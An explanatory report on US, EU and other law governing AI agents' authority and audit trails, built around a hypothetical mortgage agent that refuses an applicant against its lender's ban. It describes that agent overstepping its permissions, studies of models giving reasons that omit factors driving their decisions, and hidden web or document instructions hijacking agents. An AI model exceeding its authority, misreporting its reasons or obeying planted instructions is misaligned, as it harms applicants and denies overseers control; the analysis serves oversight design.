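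A refused applicant can then ask how to obtain and correct the personal data behind the decision. This right covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. It would help in the mortgage example because the $68,000 income is a factual error that a pay slip would prove. It would be much less useful to an applicant with an unfairly low risk score.

She can also request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, suitable training, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the technology's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to that output. But the law does not require a person to approve a refusal in advance, so an agent may still refuse people by itself.

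The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make review considerably stricter. Automated technology could not assist the reviewer, and where possible the lender would have to suspend the refusal until the review ended. But in one of the draft's examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is too low, and the reviewer only has to check that the system worked properly. That check would miss the mortgage error if the lender's agent had correctly applied its criteria to an incorrect income figure. Elsewhere in the draft, reviewers are expected to look at further evidence when a system lacked important information, so it would help the applicant to send her pay slips with the request.

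Deployers must keep records of their compliance with the law for three years. These may include version numbers and logs of changes to the system, which would not connect the false figure to the refusal. The draft rules could require more in practice, because under the August version a lender fails to comply if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a refusal.

The October version also requires a lender to name each source of the data, and presumes that the lender knows where its vendors got their data. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with complex supply chains and wants them to disclose only categories, such as "public records". This objection has force when data has passed through several brokers, but much less when the lender's own agent asked one vendor for one figure, because the applicant would need the vendor's name to trace it.

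### The vendor, the enforcer and California's parallel rules

Unlike most sector rules, the Colorado law can bind the income-checking vendor directly. A company that does business in the state and designs a component for use in covered technology can count as a developer. It must then give the lender instructions, known limitations and notice of material updates. In a discrimination case, a court would divide responsibility between lender and vendor according to fault. A related provision voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for discrimination the other committed (Holland & Knight, 2026). A large vendor therefore can't use its bargaining power to make a small lender cover that liability.

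Only the attorney general can enforce the duties of notice, record keeping and review, and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that the office thinks can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. The department can also use its existing staff, but it will probably depend on complaints much more than a bank supervisor does.

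According to Crenshaw, who wants a binding delay of at least twelve months, the department has also said it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups have raised possible conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January but had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

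California's regulations on automated decisions, made under its privacy law, take effect the same day. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that they apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover a system if a loan officer is properly involved in the decision. Where they do apply, they give people more choice, because a company generally has to let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. The regulations cover only larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data, and the privacy law exempts much of the financial data that lenders hold.

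### Companies that already have a regulator

Colorado treats banks, insurers and health providers differently. The 2024 act would have treated a bank as compliant if its supervisor examined it under AI guidance at least as strict as the act. The new law has no such exemption for banks, as Particle News also reports. A bank might have struggled to use the old exemption for an agent anyway, because federal guidance on models now excludes agents.

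Colorado's automated decision-making technology (ADMT) law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to the state's separate statute on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. They still have to follow the ADMT law when they use the technology to hire or manage staff.

Colorado's law exempts most health providers and health plans, and the companies that work for them, except in employment decisions. To qualify, a provider must operate from a location in Colorado. The law also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. Patients receive a general notice that the provider uses advanced technology, and fuller information if it uses automated decision-making technology to decide who qualifies for financial help. If a clinic's AI agent wrongly turned a patient away, she would have fewer rights under this law than a mortgage applicant, even though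 the harm might be greater.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a company that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, the company may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies in any industry, whether or not anyone made a "decision".

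The law's sponsor had chatbots in mind, and Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions some that coaxed children into self-harm. But the law's wording also covers agents that send a customer's savings to a stranger, delete a company's files or order the wrong medicine, so it applies to many actions that Colorado's law misses.

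The statute removes a defence but does not make companies automatically liable. Under California's ordinary negligence rule, as the California Legislature set it out in its analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A customer still has to prove her case under that rule or some other law. The company can dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

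A defendant could dispute foreseeability and so revive part of the argument that the statute bars. A lender could not argue that its agent refused the applicant on its own initiative, but it could perhaps argue that it had forbidden refusals and had no reason to expect one. That argument will weaken as regulators publish warnings about agents that exceed their authority, and as companies record earlier cases in their own logs. The lender could also blame the vendor for the false income, and the court would then need evidence of which agent did what. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

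Colorado's new law similarly provides that using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in a consequential decision is no defence to any obligation under state or federal law. California's provision is broader because it covers every kind of harm from AI, but it applies only in lawsuits, so it offers little to someone whose loss is too small to sue over.

### Texas and the laws on frontier developers

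The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, mainly bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. A discriminatory effect does not by itself prove intent. A lender would therefore not breach the act if its agent swapped two digits by mistake or merely exceeded its authority. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act.

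California, New York and Illinois have passed another kind of law, which regulates developers of the most powerful "frontier" models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties. The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

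These laws may reduce the chance that a model helps someone attack a power grid or escapes its developer's control. They do not regulate how a lender's agent may use that model, and a wrongful mortgage refusal is far less severe than the harms they address. The lender has no duties under them unless it also develops such models.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

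The White House's 2026 policy framework again asked Congress to limit state AI laws. It proposed protecting uses of AI that would be lawful without the technology, which could threaten Colorado's law. Under that law, a lender may owe an applicant a second review if its AI agent refuses her, but owes none if a loan officer refuses her without using any technology. A federal statute of this kind might also displace California's AB 316, which singles out AI, while leaving the state's ordinary negligence rule in place. Both effects would depend heavily on the statute's exact wording.

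Congress does not appear to have enacted such a statute by early December 2026. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending case could delay Colorado's new law. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both Colorado's law and California's regulations.

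## Delegated authority: which rules limit what an agent may do

The mortgage lender's agent rejected an applicant despite being told not to reject anyone. When a human agent disobeys instructions in this way, courts apply the law of agency, which governs what happens when one person acts for another. Agency law treats the rejection as the lender's own act, but it doesn't require the lender to limit what the agent may do. Few banking or AI rules require such limits either.

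### What agency law settles

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the main summary of American agency law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

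An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This can include things the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose only instruction is to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. He probably has authority to do so, because a reasonable assistant could think that speed mattered more than price.

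Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's record company let its agent hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. The agent promised them unconditional pay, which was normal in the trade, and the company had to honour the promise. In a 2006 case, a man with a company's email address bought $115,757 worth of old railway cars and didn't pay. The court did not hold the company liable, because an email address alone is weak evidence of authority to buy them.

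A computer program can't be an agent in this legal sense, because only a person or an organisation can hold rights and owe duties. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who went on a "frolic" of his own, but a firm can't use that defence when its program malfunctions, even unexpectedly.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, takes the same approach. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The official comments call an "electronic agent" a tool of the person who uses it. They assume that a program acts only within its preset programming, but they also allow for future AI that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", which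 courts can take into account.

Rules on delegated authority determine whom an agent's actions bind. A firm that lets an AI agent make contracts will generally have to keep them. A Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible in 2024 when its chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer.

The rules restrain an AI agent much less than a human one. A human agent has a legal duty to stay within his authority, and the principal can dismiss or sue him if he doesn't. Neither the duty nor the penalties apply to a program, so an instruction to it is only as reliable as the system that carries it out.

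Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, rather than applying it directly to software. They rely partly on APIs to do this, the interfaces through which one program accepts requests from another. If a shop's API has no function for changing prices, an agent that can reach the shop only through that API cannot change them. Desai and Riedl argue that such limits can control software better than penalties control people. Their argument is strong for narrow functions like changing prices, but much weaker for email.

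### The mortgage refusal step by step

The refusal involved four steps:

1. The lender permits its agent to approve loans of up to $400,000 and tells it to refer every other application to a loan officer.
2. The lender's agent asks the vendor's agent for the applicant's income, as it is allowed to do.
3. The vendor's agent reports $68,000 instead of $86,000. This is a mistake but not an excess of authority, because its job is to report incomes.
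4. The lender's agent emails a refusal and so exceeds its authority. It would have done so even if the income figure had been right.

The vendor's program is not legally the lender's subagent, because a subagent also has to be a person or an organisation. The lender's claim over the wrong figure is against the vendor company, usually under their contract. The lender is responsible to the applicant for the letter.

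The table applies each regime to the refusal, assuming that the lender operates where the regime applies.

| Regime | Must the lender limit what the agent may do? | Must the system enforce the limit? | What can follow the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | No | No | The refusal counts as the lender's own act |
| US guidance on bank models | No, because it excludes agents | No | Supervisors can still act on a breach of law or an unsafe practice |
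| OCC framework for examiners | No, but a bank may document permitted actions | No | Examiners may ask about the agent's permissions |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contracts | No, they require only general AI policies | Only limits on system access, for Freddie Mac's apartment lenders | Contract remedies for the buyer of the loans |
| British bank supervision | No specific limit | No | Regulators may act against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps |
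| Singapore's framework for agents | Recommended | Recommended | No penalty under the framework |
| EU data protection law | Partly, because it restricts fully automated decisions | No specific method | The applicant can usually demand human review |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Arguably, as a duty on the provider | Arguably, as a duty on the provider | Authorities can order changes or impose fines |
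| Colorado's 2026 law, from January 2027 | No | No | Explanation, correction of data and human review |
| California's AB 316 | No | No | The lender can't argue in court that the AI acted autonomously |

The entries for the EU AI Act are marked "arguably" because they depend on Nannini and colleagues' strict reading of the provider's duties. EU data protection law is clearer. It generally gives people a right not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them, although a lender can rely on exceptions such as explicit consent.

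In the American regimes, the lender chooses whether to bar its agent from refusing applicants. If it had allowed refusals, the same refusal letter would have been fully authorised and the applicant no better off. The agent's breach of the ban is still useful evidence that the lender's controls failed, but it is not in itself a wrong against the applicant.

Some rules outside lending limit what an agent may do, but each covers only a narrow kind of action. The market access rule requires brokers to block certain orders automatically, Utah's agreements with health companies list what an AI may prescribe, and California allows only qualified professionals to refuse care on an insurer's behalf.

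China has the closest thing to a general rule on delegated authority. In May 2026 its internet regulator and two other bodies issued a document that distinguishes decisions only the user may make from those an agent may make with the user's authorisation and those it may make by itself. Users must be able to learn about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep ultimate control over them. But the document does not have the force of law, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

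### Payments by a customer's own agent

When a customer lets her own agent pay from her bank account, she may have to bear the cost of its mistakes. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments. A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. After that she can lose up to $500, and there is no limit if she waits more than 60 days, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

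A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But the definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if a relative or co-worker with access exceeds the authority given.

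An AI agent may not be a "person" under this rule. The definition that Lexaris reproduces covers only people and organisations, so a customer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to software. But she would probably still lose. An unauthorised transfer must also be initiated by a "person" other than the consumer, and if the agent is only her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the exclusion would apply because she gave that company access.

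Suppose a bank customer permits her agent to pay bills of up to $200 and it sends $900 to the wrong company. She probably couldn't recover the loss from the bank. She would have a much better claim if she had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, or if a thief had obtained her login by fraud. The outcome is less clear if the agent follows instructions that an attacker hid on a web page, because the attacker stole the money without ever holding her login, and the agent used access that she gave it. The Consumer Bankers Association raises the problem of compromised agents but doesn't resolve it.

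Lawyers disagree about how clear the rule is. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), it is "largely settled" between customer and bank that a customer who hands over her credentials is responsible for what follows, whether a human or an AI uses them. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may have to cover agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. Goodwin's reading fits the regulation's text better, because it is hard to call a transfer incorrect when its amount and recipient are exactly what the agent specified.

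PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Federal law bars banks from making customers waive their rights under Regulation E, but if the regulation already leaves a loss with the customer, a term that says so doesn't waive any right. Other banks are trying to avoid the question of who bears these losses by keeping agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

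Credit cards give consumers somewhat more protection. A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the customer can dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. Businesses have less protection. If a business and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even if the payment was unauthorised.

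The customer may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent, and Goodwin sees such claims as the main unsettled area. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. A human travel agent would know not to book it. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, while the company could argue that its agent did exactly what she asked.

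The outcome would depend heavily on records. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, keep records and apply controls that match the user's limits. These private rules require a system to enforce an agent's limits, which most of the regimes in the table do not.

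### Limits that software enforces

The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it few permissions. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and partner agencies in four other countries published guidance on adopting agents. They recommend minimal privileges, controlled access to tools, strong identities for agents and human approval for riskier actions. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Hogan Lovells thinks it may become an early security baseline.

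A system can't apply an agent's limits if it can't recognise the agent. If the mortgage agent logs in with a loan officer's account, the lender's software will let it do whatever the officer may do, including refusing applicants. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. The paper, which created no requirements, proposed a project to show how firms could use existing identity standards to recognise agents and control their access.

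Signed delegation lets an agent prove what its principal has permitted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a version that builds on the common standards for logging in to one service using an account from another. One digital token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A service can check the delegation token's signature before it acts, so an agent can't widen its own authority by editing the token.

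In the mortgage example, the lender's token could permit its agent to request income data and issue approvals up to $400,000. The system that issues decisions would then reject a refusal from the agent, because the token doesn't permit refusals. But a signature can't show that the principal understood what she signed. Stephen T, a fraud specialist who answered the Financial Stability Board's consultation on AI, warns in his *Response to Consultation* that criminals will trick people into granting agents overly broad permissions, much as they now trick people into sending payments.

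Stephen T wants spending caps, lists of permitted recipients and limits on transaction speed to operate outside the model, so that an agent can't override them. He also wants firms to protect these settings from unnoticed changes and apply the same limits to every payment channel, because an agent blocked on one channel may use another. Switching an agent off should also cancel its open sessions and any access it has passed to other agents. He cites a 2026 survey in which about 34% of 230 American banking professionals named "kill-switch" procedures as the AI risk for which their institution was least prepared.

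GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* argues for a stricter separation, in which a model could propose an action but a separate system would check it against the firm's policies, permissions and verified facts before it was carried out. GOLDAi's founder sells such technology, has applied for a patent and reports no comparison with other methods, so the only support for the proposal is the reasoning behind the design. That reasoning is sound for a ban on refusals, which a program can check. It helps less with the income figure, because the separate system would also need a reliable way to verify it.

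### Approval by a person

Human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow, works only if the person really checks.

Many users stop approving each action once they are used to an agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems, which can be sensible in programming because many mistakes are easy to undo. It would be a poor way to supervise refusals of applications, because an applicant may lose the house before anyone notices a mistake.

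Even people who look at each case can follow a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

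Loan officers might catch errors more reliably than radiologists, because a pay slip is much easier to read than a mammogram, but only if they check the pay slip. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 loan refusals and ten are based on an incorrect income. If loan officers caught errors at the same rate as the most experienced radiologists, the lender would still issue five or six of those ten refusals, each recorded as approved by a person.

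Attackers can also target reviewers. Stephen T expects them to send many harmless requests until reviewers approve by reflex, and then to slip in a harmful one. He suggests that people set the limits, examine exceptions and sample other decisions.

Reviewing a sample of decisions suits small payments better than mortgage refusals, which are serious, and few enough for an officer to check each one. The lender could show the officer the pay slip next to the figure the agent used, and ask her to enter the income herself before she sees the agent's recommendation. The lender could also add a few test cases with known errors to her queue and measure how many she catches.

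## Action lineage: which rules require a traceable record

None of the main American and European rules on banking, brokerage, health or AI expressly requires a firm to record how each of its agent's actions led to the next, though several require parts of that record. For the refused mortgage, a 1970s American lending regulation would preserve more of the evidence than the new AI statutes would.

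### Logs, lineage and explanations

A log lists events in chronological order, while action lineage shows how each event depended on earlier ones. In the mortgage example, lineage would show that the agent used the vendor's figure of $68,000 to calculate the applicant's loan-to-income ratio and based its refusal on that ratio. An explanation would give the reason the agent refused her instead of referring her to a loan officer.

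*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats the ordered chain of actions as the thing to audit, because harm comes from a sequence rather than a single step. It also distinguishes watching a system from being able to prove afterwards what the system did. To provide that proof, a firm can store a digital fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its stored fingerprint. This protects the record from tampering but doesn't make it correct, so an error like the $68,000 figure would be preserved too.

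Even a complete log may not show who permitted an action. The lender's email system would record that the agent's account sent the refusal with a valid login, but not who had asked the agent to handle the application or what that request allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an action like this as more dangerous than one with no valid login, because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate.

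According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), an investigator needs to know who started the task and what that person could authorise at the time, which agent passed authority to which, what data each agent read and under what permission, and which results went into the final output. The record should contain all of this so that nobody has to consult the live system. Suppose an agent approves a $450,000 loan that exceeds the limit at the time, and a month later the lender raises the limit to $500,000. Anyone who checked only the current settings would think the approval was authorised.

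Darapaneni and colleagues include a field for the source of each instruction. In their example, the field still shows that an instruction came from retrieved content after agents have summarised it twice. This would matter if an applicant's document contained a hidden instruction to approve her loan. Without the field, that instruction could appear to come from the lender by the time it reached the agent that acts on it.

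### How far to trust an agent's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can leave out something that changed the answer, so a firm that saves it as the explanation may have an incomplete one. Researchers test for this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

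In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions that included 2,500 invented loan applications. They changed one detail at a time to find those that altered decisions but that the models rarely cited. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. When the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

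*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a mortgage audit, found differences in both the models' decisions and the reasons they gave. The audit gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. The applicant's finances were the same in both, but one version placed the home in a neighbourhood with many minority residents and the other in a mostly white one with similar incomes. Three of the models denied the first version significantly more often. The largest difference was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of applications in one version and 34.0% in the other.

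The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for the version in the minority neighbourhood. A lender that compared only approval rates would have missed this. Agarwal and colleagues also found that telling the models to be fair did not reliably help and widened the difference in how often they gave the vague reason "Other".

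The audit doesn't show how lenders' own systems behave. Its prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a lender would have little reason to do, and the models it tested are much smaller than the best commercial ones. The models also had to choose from nine standard reasons, none of which mentions the neighbourhood. Still, real denial notices use similar lists, so the same omission could happen in practice.

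Other evidence is more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, as with a long calculation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations generally helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. About 7% of explanations from leading models misled every predictor, as did about 15% from two small models. An error rate of 7% may be tolerable for spotting general problems, but it is high for establishing why one person lost a house.

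Stated reasons are therefore worth keeping as evidence of what the agent wrote, but they can't replace lineage, even when they are faithful. For example, the mortgage agent might accurately report that it judged the applicant's income too low for the loan, even though it had her income wrong.

### A record of the mortgage refusal

The table lists what the lender would need to record to trace the refusal to the wrong income figure. The last column lists the American rules that expressly call for each item. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and "Colorado" means the state's 2026 law on automated decisions.

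| Field | Entry | Links back to | Rules that call for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | At 10:00 the lender's intake system asks the agent to process the application | The employee responsible for the intake system | None |
| Permission | Approve loans up to $400,000 and refer all others | The manager who set the limit | None |
| Model version | The version of the model and of the agent's standing instructions | The lender's list of approved versions | Colorado |
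| Data received | An application form that gives her income as $86,000 | Instruction | Regulation B; Colorado, for types and sources of data |
| Tool call | At 10:01 the agent asks the vendor's agent to verify her income | Instruction, permission and application form | None |
| Vendor's reply | At 10:02 the vendor's agent returns $68,000 and a reference number | Tool call | Regulation B; Colorado, for the source |
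| Action | At 10:03 the agent emails a refusal, citing a loan of 5.7 times her income | Vendor's reply, model version and permission | Regulation B; Colorado |
| Reviewer | None | Action | Colorado, if she later asks for a review |

An investigator would start with the refusal and work backwards. They would trace the ratio of 5.7 to the vendor's reply and see from the application form that the reply was probably wrong. The permission entry also shows that the agent had no authority to refuse anyone, which is a separate failure.

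The links are less certain where they pass through a language model. The record can prove which income an ordinary program used to calculate the ratio, but if a model reads thirty documents and then writes a letter, the record proves only that the wrong figure was among its inputs. The lender could test whether that figure led to the refusal by rerunning the case with $86,000 and seeing whether the loan is still refused. It would need to do this several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Arcuschin and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues used essentially this method. A lender can use it only if it has saved the inputs and can still run the same model version.

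Some vendors already sell part of such a record. The mortgage technology company TRUE links each figure to its place on the page of the borrower's document, and keeps the model's original output, the separately checked value and any changes by staff. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* (2026) says that these controls are the company's own and that Fannie Mae doesn't require them. They would help with swapped digits, because an employee could see the pay slip beside the figure. But they track the data, and would not by themselves show whether the agent had permission to refuse.

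### What firms must keep, and for how long

| Rule | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for credit | Events that a high-risk system records automatically | At least six months, for logs the firm controls; financial firms keep them with the records that financial law requires |
| Colorado's 2026 law, from January 2027 | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | At least three years after the decision for a deployer, or after creating the record for a developer |
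| Regulation B | The application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice of the decision | 25 months after the lender notifies a consumer |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' accounts, orders and business communications, among others | Six years for ledgers and daily trade records; three years for order records and communications |
| Security rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and security documentation | No stated period for activity logs; six years for the documentation |
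| Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's AI terms | Information about a lender's AI, on request | None in Fannie Mae's letter |

The periods for brokers and health providers are long-standing ones, and both the SEC and the health department have considered changes to these rules.

Regulation B is the most useful of these to the refused applicant. It requires the lender to keep the recorded information it used to evaluate her, including the $68,000 figure from the vendor. But she generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the lender could lawfully delete the figure almost three years before that period ends. The regulation also doesn't require the lender to record the agent's permission or its request to the vendor.

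Under Colorado's law, a loan applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data. The lender has to supply these only as far as the developer has given it the necessary information. It may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant.

The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the EU Act's requirement that a high-risk system be able to record events relevant to finding risks, detecting substantial modifications and monitoring the system in use. Every field in the mortgage record could be relevant to one of these purposes, but the article names none of them for credit. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The article does not explicitly require lenders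 to record who reviewed a refusal.

Technical standards may add the missing detail. Nannini and colleagues identify a draft European standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and a draft international standard on AI system logging. The European draft was still confidential and open to revision in early 2026, so providers could not safely design their records around it.

The retention period depends partly on who runs the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep only the logs under its control, and the Act gives providers a matching duty. If the lender's agent runs on its provider's servers, the lender may therefore hold very few logs. For a bank, financial law will usually set the period, which can be much longer than six months.

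The HIPAA Security Rule has the same gap as Rule 17a-4. A hospital's records would show that an agent opened a patient's file, but the rule doesn't expressly require a link to whatever led the agent to do so.

Fannie Mae's AI terms require no such link either, but its rules are much more exact for online notarisation, in which a notary witnesses a signature by video. Tenaco's *Fannie Mae Issues Servicing Guide Announcement SVC-2026-04* explains that a company collecting loan payments must keep the notary's audit trail in the loan file and pass it to any company that takes over the loan. Fannie Mae could require something similar for AI, but the loan files it receives would still cover only loans that lenders had approved.

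### A chain that crosses companies

An investigator can use the lender's record to trace the error to the vendor's reply, but only the vendor can show whether its agent misread the pay slip or copied the number wrongly.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes three difficulties with such chains. The first is matching events from several systems, since the lender and the vendor may use different formats and their clocks may be out of sync. The second is preserving context, since the vendor's agent may be told only to verify an income, and not that the request belongs to a mortgage application. The third is keeping all the logs until someone needs them. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the lender's 25 months of records won't show what went wrong.

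Shared identifiers help match log entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every exchange between agents carry one identifier for the whole task, another for the current step and a third for the step that called it. The lender's agent would send its identifiers with the income request, and the vendor would store them beside its own. An investigator could then find the right entry without comparing times. The guide also recommends logging each agent's identity and the authorisation it used.

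Web services already pass identifiers like these under Trace Context, a W3C web standard. Engineers designed it mainly for finding faults, and it allows a service at the edge of a secure network to replace the incoming identifier with a new one. There are good security reasons for this, but it can break the chain where the lender's system meets the vendor's. To preserve lineage, the vendor would have to store the old identifier with the new one.

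Researchers have also proposed ways to identify the agents themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Later work, such as South and colleagues' proposal for signed delegation, adds digital signatures. The vendor could sign each reply, so that it couldn't later deny having sent $68,000. *Agent Flight Recorder* goes further by placing fingerprints of the records on a blockchain, where neither company could replace them unnoticed.

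None of these methods gives the lender a right to see the vendor's records, so that right usually has to come from a contract. The EU Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and these could well cover logs. But a lender that only deploys the system is not a party to them. Under the Digital Omnibus, in the text from the Council of the EU, the duty to have an agreement also doesn't apply to tools, other than general-purpose models, that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence.

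*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task of keeping the combined record in order to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. In the mortgage example, that would be the lender. Responsibility is less clear if the vendor's agent also coordinates agents from other companies, because there would then be two coordinators and neither could see the whole chain.

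In most cases, it may be enough for the vendor to send each income figure with the model version, the document its agent read and where on the page it found the number. The lender could then find the swapped digits without access to the rest of the vendor's system.

### Cost, privacy and volume

Detailed record-keeping slows an agent down and costs money to build. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) treats an audit trail as good for trust and compliance but bad for performance, because the system records each action as it works. The delay hardly matters for a mortgage, which takes weeks anyway, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that trades shares. Even where the delay doesn't matter, a small lender may find the engineering expensive.

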